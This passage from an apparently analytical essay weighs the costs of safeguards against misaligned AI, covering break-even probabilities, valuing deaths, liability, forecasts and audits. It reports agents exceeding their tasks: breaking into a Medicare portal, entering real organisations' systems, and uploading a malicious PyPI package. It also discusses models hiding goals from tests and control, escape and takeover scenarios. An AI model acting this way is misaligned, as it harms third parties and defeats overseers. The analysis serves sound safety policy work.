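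Users may also move to a weaker model, from the same developer or another, that poses less risk of catastrophe. The Amazon researchers' technique got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same exploit. Blocking that request therefore inconvenienced users without keeping the information from anyone.

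If every developer had to use the same safeguard, customers would have less reason to leave a developer for using it. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, and OpenAI supports international standards for when development should slow or stop. Such rules would reduce what a developer loses by being cautious. But delays could harm users more, because they could no longer turn to a rival while they waited.

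### Adding up the costs

The following invented example shows how these costs could add up to the $0.5 billion in the running example. Customers value a year's use of a model at $8 billion and pay $4 billion for it, and the computing costs the developer $1 billion. The safeguard has these effects:

- Monitoring adds 20% to the cost of half the computing.
- Staff deal with 100 alerts a day, at $300 each.
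- The safeguard sends 4% of use, all of it harmless, to a model that is worth a quarter less.
- The main model becomes 1% less useful.
- The release is four weeks late, at $50 million a week, split equally between the developer and users.
- 3% of customers leave for a rival whose model is worth an eighth less to them.

| Cost ($ billions) | Developer | Users | Rivals | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
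| Extra computing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Staff time | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Harmless requests rerouted | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Lost capability | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Delayed release | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Customers lost to rivals | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.09 | 0.50 |

Leaving out the rivals' gain would give a total cost of $0.59 billion and a break-even probability of 1.2%. A developer that counted only its own costs would get $0.30 billion. That lower cost alone would reduce the break-even probability, but the developer's own losses are also limited to what the company is worth. If it is worth $100 billion, the safeguard averts at most $5 billion of its expected losses, so its private break-even is at least 6%.

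Delay is the largest cost, at 40% of the total. If a developer installed the same safeguard without delaying the release, the break-even misalignment probability would be 0.6%.

### Concentrating the cost on dangerous tasks

Expensive safeguards add much less to a developer's total costs if the developer can apply them only to the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If all tasks cost the same to begin with, doubling the cost of 1% of them adds only 1% to the total, and making 0.1% of them 100 times as expensive adds only about 10%. This greatly weakens the common objection that customers will desert any developer who uses expensive safeguards.

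A safeguard that doubled the cost of all computing would cost the developer in the table $1 billion, while one that doubled it for only 1% of tasks would cost $10 million. If either safeguard halved the risk, the break-even probability would be 2% for the first and 0.02% for the second.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5, and says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. If the model's improvement is worth $50 million a week, an eight-week delay costs $400 million. If biology accounts for 5% of that value, blocking it for the same eight weeks costs $20 million.

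However, the saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks beforehand. Suppose 100 tasks in every 10,000 are dangerous, and a classifier flags 99 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. Only one in six of the 594 flagged tasks is dangerous, and doubling the cost of all of them adds 5.9% to the total cost instead of 1%. If the classifier misses half of the dangerous tasks, the safeguard is half as effective. If the developer couldn't tell tasks apart at all, adding 1% to the total cost would apply the safeguard to a random 1% of tasks, which would cover only 1% of the danger.

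Legitimate biology research can be hard to tell apart from work on weapons. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic needed about two months to narrow its biology block, and it still can't distinguish much of the professional research from weapons work.

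A safeguard meant for some users may have to cover everyone if the developer can't tell who those users are. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It began restoring general access on 1 July.

Misalignment makes sorting harder still, because the danger may come from the model rather than the request. GPT-6.1 Astra was willing to go beyond its assigned tasks, so it might cause harm even when the request was harmless. OpenAI avoids relying on the request alone by monitoring what the model does. It reserves its most compute-intensive checks for suspicious activity, but the whole system still adds about 20% to the computing it covers, compared with 1% in the simple example.

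Developers can also limit which copies of a model are able to take dangerous actions. Most employees of a company can't make payments from its bank account and have to ask one of the few who can. Similarly, a developer could deny most copies of a model access to the internet and important systems, and check every action of the few copies that have access. This fails if the other copies have more access than intended, or if something they produce, such as a few lines of code, looks harmless but later runs on an important system.

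## Putting a value on the catastrophe

Doubling the catastrophe loss *L* or halving the safeguard's cost halves the break-even probability. But while two careful estimates of the cost might differ by a factor of ten, defensible estimates of *L* differ by a factor of billions, mostly because they differ in whose losses they include.

### Where to measure the loss from

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures harm from a baseline in which nobody deploys the AI. Even a robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below that baseline, so the paper adds a second reference point to show how bad an outcome is. This second point is the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences, roughly what would remain if all the improvements people have made disappeared. An AI's performance is more catastrophic the further it moves the world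 from the first point towards the second.

In a break-even calculation, *L* is the difference between the catastrophe and what the same model would have delivered if nothing had gone wrong, so it has to include any benefits that the catastrophe cuts off. The no-AI baseline suits the question of whether an AI has done harm, but it can give the wrong *L* here. Suppose an AI would add $1,000 billion of value if aligned, but if misaligned would certainly destroy $1,000 billion of existing value and deliver nothing. Building it gains or loses the same amount, so the break-even probability of misalignment for not building it is 50%. Measuring the loss from the no-AI baseline would set *L* at $1,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion and give a break-even probability of 100%.

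The mistake is small when the model is worth little compared with what it could destroy. For the $20 billion model discussed earlier, including its lost benefits in *L* lowers the break-even probability for not building it from 20% to 19.6%.

### Valuing deaths

The worst AI catastrophes would kill people, and US agencies use the value of a statistical life to put a dollar figure on preventing deaths. Economists estimate this value from what people say they would pay to remove a small risk of death, or from the extra wages for dangerous jobs and the prices of bike helmets and smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

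At $10 million per life, the $1,000 billion loss in the running example equals 100,000 deaths. The deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, which would lower the break-even probability from 1% to 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 3,300,000), or about 0.0003% (1 in 330,000). Using $14.2 million per life would make it about 1 in 470,000, so the exact value of a life matters far less than the number of lives.

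In the running example, the safeguard costs as much as 50 lives are worth, and if the model is misaligned, it prevents 5% of the possible deaths on average. It is therefore worthwhile when the probability of misalignment times the number of lives at stake exceeds 1,000.

Nobody has to pay the $3,300 trillion loss, which may seem absurd because it is more than a century of US output. Martin and Pindyck (2020) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that the value of a statistical life, applied to a whole population, can easily exceed everything the country will produce over the next 40 years. The safeguard itself costs about $1.52 per American. At the break-even probability, it lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 6.6 million, and people would pay $1.52 for that reduction at a rate of $10 million per statistical life.

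The method is less reliable for large risks. As Martin and Pindyck explain, it describes how people trade money against small risks, and they might pay much more than it implies to avoid certain death. But they can't pay more than they have. Hugonnier and colleagues, whom Martin and Pindyck cite, estimate the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but the amount people would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000. Even at $447,000 per American, the break-even probability in the running example would be only 0.007%.

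Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into an equally bad fall in everyone's consumption, which avoids valuing a catastrophe at more than the whole economy. At a typical value of a statistical life, a pandemic that killed 5% of the population would be as bad as a 21% to 26% fall in consumption, depending on how risk-averse people are. One that killed 10% would be as bad as a 31% to 41% fall, less than twice as much. Some economic models of AI risk, including Charles Jones's, also start from the value of a statistical life.

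### What a company can lose

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion pays for the whole safeguard and would lose everything in the catastrophe. Its break-even probability is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 400), or 2.5%. That figure is the same whether the catastrophe kills 100,000 people or every American, but in the second case it is 8,250 times the public's break-even probability. If the developer also counts the lives of 5,000 employees at $10 million each, its loss rises by $50 billion and its break-even probability falls only slightly, to 2.2%.

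The threat of lawsuits doesn't close this gap, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave them owing $100,000 the same as one that would leave them owing $30,000. Such people take part in too many risky activities and may take too little care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

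They also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. If the $400 billion developer insured itself against a $1 trillion catastrophe, the share would be 60%.

The size of the gap depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever its model causes the catastrophe, so a safeguard that halves the risk halves its expected payments. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took too little care. If courts accept the safeguard as sufficient care, installing it removes the liability. The developer's break-even probability is then 0.5 / (0.1 × 400), or 1.25%, half the figure under strict liability. For this reason, Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence.

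Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes drawbacks of both. Either requirement can keep out companies that have little money but whose activities would be beneficial. Insurance also weakens a company's incentive to be careful if the insurer can't see how careful the company is. No company or insurer could pay $3,300 trillion, so for the largest catastrophes governments would probably have to require the safeguard directly.

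### Whether future generations have to count

Arguments for preventing human extinction often appeal to the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify much more spending on prevention without this premise. They consider a set of US government programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, with a projected cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these programmes would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then has four steps:

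- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9.
- Lowering its chance by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, leaves $646 billion.

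About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The weakest assumption is that the programmes would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think the true figure is more like 0.5 points, but they defend 0.1 mainly as a cautious estimate. On their other assumptions, the programmes break even if they lower the risk by 0.06 points. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost, and that part would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.0015 points. This makes the case for spending on AI safety fairly strong, although it doesn't show that any particular safeguard works.

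On the same assumptions, the catastrophe would cost Americans $646 trillion, which gives a break-even probability of about 0.0015% in the running example. Including people in other countries, or people not yet born, lowers the break-even probability further. The table below values every life at $10 million. Its last column is for a far more expensive safeguard, giving up AI worth $100 trillion to remove the risk completely.

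| Lives at stake | Loss | Break-even for the $0.5 billion safeguard | Break-even for giving up $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the running example) | $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | Never worthwhile |
| All Americans | $3,300 trillion | 1 in 330,000 | About 30% |
| All 8 billion people alive | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 8 million | About 1% |
| Everyone alive and 1,000 times as many future people | $80 million trillion | 1 in 8 billion | About 0.001% |

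Counting future people makes little practical difference to the decision about the cheap safeguard, because someone who puts the probability of misalignment at 2% should pay for it whichever row they choose. With all American lives at stake, it is more useful to ask how strong the safeguard should be. At a 2% credence, each percentage point of effectiveness is worth $66 billion, compared with $20 million in the running example. But the choice of row determines whether to give up $100 trillion. At a 2% credence, the sacrifice is worthwhile if everyone alive counts, but not if only Americans do.

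Discounting can remove most of the effect of future people on the estimated value of the catastrophe. At 2% a year, one of the rates the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, a life saved in 500 years is worth about 1/20,000 of a life saved now. Longtermists, who give special weight to the long-term future, usually refuse to discount lives merely because they come later.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government could not adopt a policy based on the full longtermist value of avoiding catastrophe, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would reject that. They also expect such a policy to add little safety, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the best measures and later ones partly duplicate them. In their illustration, safer research and an early-warning system can each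 halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Whichever one a government adopts first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other removes only 0.25.

Voters may still be willing to pay something for future generations, and cost-benefit analysis can include that. A payment of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe. The amount people would pay may depend on how much they have thought about the issue. In a survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

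### If the same value would be lost anyway

A safeguard does less good if something else later destroys what it saved. If *r* is the chance of this, the safeguard protects only (1 − *r*)*L* on average, and the break-even probability becomes:

*p\** = *C* / (*eqL*(1 − *r*))

In the running example, a background risk of 10% raises the break-even probability from 1% to 1.1%, and a background risk of 50% doubles it to 2%. A background risk of 99% raises it to 100%, so the safeguard would break even only if the model were certain to be misaligned.

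This assumes that all the value would come after the second catastrophe. If half of it comes earlier, for example because people live some more years first, a background risk of 99% raises the break-even only to about 2%. Background risk therefore matters most to people whose *L* consists mainly of value in the distant future.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) uses an argument of this kind against research on AI control, meaning safeguards that still work when a model is trying to subvert them. Wentworth divides the future into two stages. In the first, AI systems are roughly as capable as humans and can help with research. In the second, much more capable systems will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless someone has worked out how to align them.

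Developers hope that the first systems will help them align later ones. Wentworth expects this to fail, mostly for reasons other than scheming by the AI. He thinks the first systems will produce research that looks right but isn't, and that developers will go ahead because they can't tell. Control might prevent an early takeover, but on this view most of the danger comes later.

A comment on Wentworth's post adds an example with invented numbers, in which the risk is 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Spending $1 billion on control halves the first risk, and spending the same amount on alignment lowers the second to 98%.

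| Spending | Chance of surviving the first stage | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |
| $1 billion on each | 95% | 2% | 1.90% |

The commenter argues that both kinds of work deserve billions, and presents this as the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion. The numbers do support funding both. With all American lives at stake, the 0.05 percentage points that control adds to the chance of survival are worth $1.65 trillion, so control passes a cost-benefit test. But the numbers also support Wentworth's view of priorities, because the same money does 18 times as much good when spent on alignment, which makes alignment the better use of the first billion.

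This ranking depends on the assumption that $1 billion can double the chance of surviving the second stage. Control raises the chance of surviving the first stage by a factor of about 1.06. If spending on alignment raised the chance of surviving the second stage only from 1% to 1.05%, control would be slightly better.

The safeguard may also change the background risk. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied to Wentworth that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good. He said a full estimate would also have to consider whether escaped AIs might push developers into building superintelligence they can't control. Another commenter worried that preventing minor disasters would instead increase the risk, by preventing the alarm that might make people more careful.

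Even slight effects of this kind can outweigh everything else. In the running example, where the background risk is 99%, a safeguard that lowered this risk by 0.05 percentage points would make up for its drawbacks even if the model were sound. If it instead raised the risk by 0.05 points, it would in effect double those drawbacks.

### Several catastrophes at once

Preventing a catastrophe can also be worth more when there are other risks. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that leave survivors poorer. In its simplest example, a disaster will halve consumption at a known future date, and society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If a second disaster of the same kind is also coming, society would give up as much as 40% to avert the first, because the second will leave people poorer and each dollar they keep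 will matter more to them. This holds if people are risk-averse enough, as economists usually assume.

Background risk can therefore raise or lower the break-even probability, depending on whether anyone survives. Survivors of an economic collapse would benefit even more from having avoided an AI catastrophe. The factor of (1 − *r*) applies when everyone is going to die anyway, because nobody will be left to benefit.

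The same example shows why it can be a mistake to assess catastrophes one at a time. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either disaster alone, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose averting each one costs 35%. Each then passes a cost-benefit test when assessed alone. But once society has paid to avert one, it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other. That is less than the 35% cost, so it should avert only one.

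Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to rough estimates for seven real risks, which don't include AI. The benefit of prevention exceeds the cost for each risk. Yet with moderate risk aversion, society should avert only five, all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With higher risk aversion, it should avert four, but these include the climate catastrophe, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but very severe losses.

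A $0.5 billion safeguard costs less than 0.002% of a year's US output, so a developer or regulator can safely assess it in isolation. But a society that gave up AI worth $100 trillion would have much less to spend on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and might also lose the AI's help in preventing them.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Under the formula, a large enough *L* justifies a safeguard at any given probability above zero, even one too small for anyone to estimate. With a break-even probability of 1 in 8 billion, policymakers would have to act on a single far-fetched extinction scenario, and could then have to reverse course because of another with even higher stakes. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Shulman and Thornley raise a closely related objection, that longtermist arguments justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and they propose limiting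 *L* to what living people would pay.

Another solution is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as 1 in 10,000. But small risks add up across companies, just as they do over many uses of one model. If 10,000 companies each release a model with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, each company can ignore its own risk, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%.

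The objection is also weaker when the probabilities aren't tiny. At a 1% credence in misalignment, the safeguard in the running example lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of death falls by a little under half of an American's risk of dying in a road accident over ten years, and governments take road safety seriously. The objection is much stronger against someone who puts misalignment at one in a million and still wants the safeguard because of its effect on future generations.

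A comparison that includes vast losses from misalignment should also include any vast losses the safeguard could cause. Suppose the safeguard delays medical research and so raises the chance of extinction from a pandemic by one in a million. If extinction is a loss of $80 million trillion, this adds an expected loss of $80 trillion, far more than the safeguard's $0.5 billion cost. The safeguard is then worthwhile only if it removes more extinction risk than it adds. Because it removes 5% of *p*, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 8 billion to 1 in 50,000, and a larger value for the future would barely lower it.

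## Estimating the chance of misalignment, and when an audit should decide

The hardest inputs to estimate are the credence in misalignment (*p*) and the chance that a misaligned model causes the catastrophe (*q*). Nobody has a large sample of advanced models labelled misaligned or sound from which to calculate either number, so developers have to infer both from incidents, tests, forecasts and arguments.

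### Learning from incidents

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) misbehaved, most of them from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, Information Age reported.

A count like this depends on how hard a company looks and what it decides to publish, and it leaves out how often the agents behaved well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) does give the total number of transcripts searched. In four incidents, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access. Anthropic then searched about 481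 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and found no other case as serious.

That is about 1 in 120 million. Yet in the British government's tests described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its task in 9 of 43 runs. The rates probably differ so much because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone, whereas the British tests gave it that opportunity and, as Anthropic notes, ran with the usual cyber safeguards off. Neither rate is *p*, because both depend on how much opportunity the model had to do harm.

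An incident raises *p* only if it would be more likely with a misaligned model than with an aligned one. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, which would make the attack fairly innocent. But there was clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model acted as if it knew this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

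Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is severely misaligned, and an incident like this is three times as likely if it is. The incident raises the odds of misalignment from 1:99 to 3:99, or a probability of 2.9%, which is well above the 1% break-even point in the running example.

Repeating this update for every incident would be a mistake, because agents from similar training processes probably share the same faults, such as a habit of pushing past obstacles to finish a task. If one habit explains most of OpenAI's 19 cases, the later ones add little evidence. Treating all 19 as independent would raise a 1% credence to 96%, even if each were only 1.5 times as likely with a misaligned model as with an aligned one.

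SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the August increase in its risk rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the increase was closer to a factor of 1.5 or ten.

### When nobody has found anything

Incidents mostly reveal misalignment that a model doesn't hide. For severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed, Anthropic has to argue from the lack of evidence. The company gives four reasons to think its models don't have it:

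- Its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot.
- The particular training processes it used seem somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- Its alignment tests didn't find it.

Anthropic claims only that each reason makes severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that it is "very unlikely". Several weak reasons can together make a strong one if they would fail for different causes, but evidence from earlier models and evidence from tests would both be unreliable if models could hide their goals. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly getting around oversight. Anthropic lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among the main limitations of its assessment.

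The chance that a misaligned model could hide from every test limits how much a clean record can reassure a developer. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% credence that its model is misaligned, and thinks that 10% of misaligned models could hide from every test and that the tests would certainly catch the rest. If the tests find nothing, the credence falls to about 0.5%. More tests of the same kind can't lower it further, because any misaligned model that passed the first tests would pass those too.

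### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July. They thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

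In the terms used here, METR accepted that *q* was low and left *p* open. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

It matters which of the two numbers is low. *q* is the chance that a misaligned model makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In the running example these might be 50% and 20%, which give the *q* of 10%. If a less capable model were just as likely to try but would succeed only 0.1% of the time, *q* would be 0.05%. The break-even probability would then be above 100%, as for the very limited model discussed earlier, so there would be no need to estimate *p*.

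But if the next model would succeed 20% of the time, the break-even drops to 1%. Its developer now needs to know whether *p* is above or below 1%. The weaker model's good record is almost no evidence either way, because that model may have been aligned or may simply have been incapable of causing a catastrophe.

Estimates of *q* that depend on a model's capabilities being limited can also go out of date within months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR instead based its agreement on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important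 field.

By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Forecasts for AI as a whole

Most published probabilities are about AI in general, so they don't give *p* or *q* for any one model. In an influential early example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six events happening by 2070, each conditional on the previous ones.

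| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
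| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later revised to more than 10%. Small changes are enough to move it that far, because adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the product to 12%.

A developer with a finished model already knows that it can be built and that people want it. The 40% for the difficulty of alignment is a judgement about the whole problem, so it is not an estimate of *p*. One company's model could be aligned even if alignment is generally hard. The 65% for serious damage is also too broad to use as *q*, because it covers every such system in the world over several decades.

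Surveys also combine these questions, and the wording affects the answers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. A different group, asked about people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though that is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome.

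Even one person can give very different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as putting the existential threat at more than 50% in April 2024.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in November 2026, he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed, without precautions that slow them down.

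Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (reported in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover.

*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI takeover within three years is close to 50% if developers don't take proactive steps. This fits his one-year figures, since a constant risk of 21% a year compounds to about 50% over three years.

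Christiano also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence built without precautions would take over more than 30% of the time. This estimate is closer to what a developer needs, but it combines the chance that such a system is misaligned with the chance that a misaligned one succeeds. Some of his reasons also concern capabilities more than goals. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

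Some estimates are much lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while the AI experts who took part gave 3%.

To compare such figures with a break-even, we can convert them into a chance of catastrophe per model. The table assumes that the risk is the same every year and is split equally among 20 models.

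| Forecast | Total | Per year | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: takeover within a year | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hinton's advice to governments: extinction within 20 years | 10% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Carlsmith, revised: existential catastrophe by 2070 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| AI researchers: extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% | 0.0002% |

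In the running example, the safeguard is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe (*p* times *q*) is above 0.1%. Only Christiano's forecast is that high, but the forecasts concern something much worse than the example's $1,000 billion loss. If the catastrophe would kill every American, the threshold falls to about 0.00003%, and even the superforecasters' figure is eight times that. People whose forecasts differ by a factor of 2,000 should therefore agree that it is worth buying a $0.5 billion safeguard that halves one model's share of the risk.

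However, the assumption that all models are equally dangerous is doubtful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. If he is right, today's models account for much less than an equal share of the risk, and some later models for much more. Most forecasters also expect developers to take some precautions, so their estimates are too low for a model with no safeguards.

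### When an audit can change the decision

A developer can audit the model before deciding on safeguards, rather than rely on a rough estimate of *p*. The audit is useful only if its result could change what the developer does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* turned this idea into two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

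Suppose a free audit flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones. A flag is six times as likely for a misaligned model as for a sound one, so it multiplies the odds of misalignment by six. A pass multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The break-even probability in the running example is still 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

Without an audit, a developer would use the safeguard if their credence in misalignment were above 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and would do nothing if it were below. A flag should change the mind of a developer who starts below this threshold if it raises the odds above it, which requires prior odds of at least 1 to 594, a probability of 0.17%. A pass should change the mind of a developer who starts above the threshold if it lowers the odds below it, which requires prior odds of at most 1 to 44, a probability of 2.2%.

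The general formulas use *H* and *B* from the medical version of the rule, the cost of safeguarding a sound model ($0.5 billion here) and the net gain from safeguarding a misaligned one ($49.5 billion). If the audit flags a share *s* of misaligned models and a share *f* of sound ones, the thresholds are:

*p*(lower) = *fH* / (*fH* + *sB*)

*p*(upper) = (1 − *f*)*H* / ((1 − *f*)*H* + (1 − *s*)*B*)

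At the lower threshold, the expected loss from safeguarding sound models by mistake equals the expected benefit of catching misaligned ones. At the upper threshold, the expected benefit of sparing sound models the safeguards equals the expected loss from releasing misaligned models that passed the audit.

| Credence before the audit | After a flag | After a pass | Best policy | Value of the audit |
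|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.04% | No safeguard, whatever the result | $0 |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% | Follow the audit | $99 million |
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% | Follow the audit | $248 million |
| 2% | 10.9% | 0.9% | Follow the audit | $45 million |
| 3% | 15.7% | 1.4% | Safeguard, whatever the result | $0 |

The $248 million can be worked out from a group of 1,000 models, of which 10 are misaligned. The audit flags 6 of the misaligned models and 99 of the 990 sound ones. Safeguards on these 105 models cost $52.5 billion and avert an expected $300 billion of losses, a net gain of $247.5 billion, or about $248 million for each of the 1,000 models. Safeguards on all 1,000 models would cost $500 billion and avert an expected $500 billion of losses, for no net gain.

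About 94% of the flagged models are sound, but ignoring the audit would be a mistake, because the loss from a needless safeguard is only about 1% of the gain from a needed one.

### Paying for an audit and choosing how strict to make it

Audits are rarely free. Suppose this one delays the release by two weeks, at a cost of $50 million a week. If the developer's credence in misalignment is 1%, the audit still yields a net gain of $148 million. But the delay narrows the range of credences for which the audit is worthwhile to between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and a developer outside that range should decide without it.

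Developers can often make an audit catch more misaligned models by accepting more false alarms. The audit should be stricter when the developer already thinks misalignment is more likely. At a credence of 1%, a hypothetical stricter version that flags 80% of misaligned models and 30% of sound ones is worth $248 million, the same as the original. At 0.5%, the stricter version is worth $49 million, compared with $99 million for the original. At 2%, it is worth $145 million, compared with $45 million.

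A second audit helps if its mistakes have different causes. If two audits are independent and each has the original error rates, two flags could justify a safeguard for a developer who initially put the chance of misalignment at 0.03%, and two passes could justify leaving it out for one who started at 4.9%. But if both audits use similar questions, a misaligned model that can pass one can probably pass the other, so a second pass adds little.

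Who acts on the audit result also matters. The $400 billion developer discussed earlier, which counts only its own losses, has a break-even of 2.5%. Using the same free audit, it would ignore a flag if its credence were below 0.43%, and it would release a model that passed if its credence were as high as 5.5%. At a credence of 0.3%, the public would want the developer to act on a flag, but the developer would prefer to ignore it. At 3%, the public would want the safeguard whatever the result, but the developer would skip it if the model passed. Publishing the result doesn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the result and still disagree about whether to impose the safeguard.

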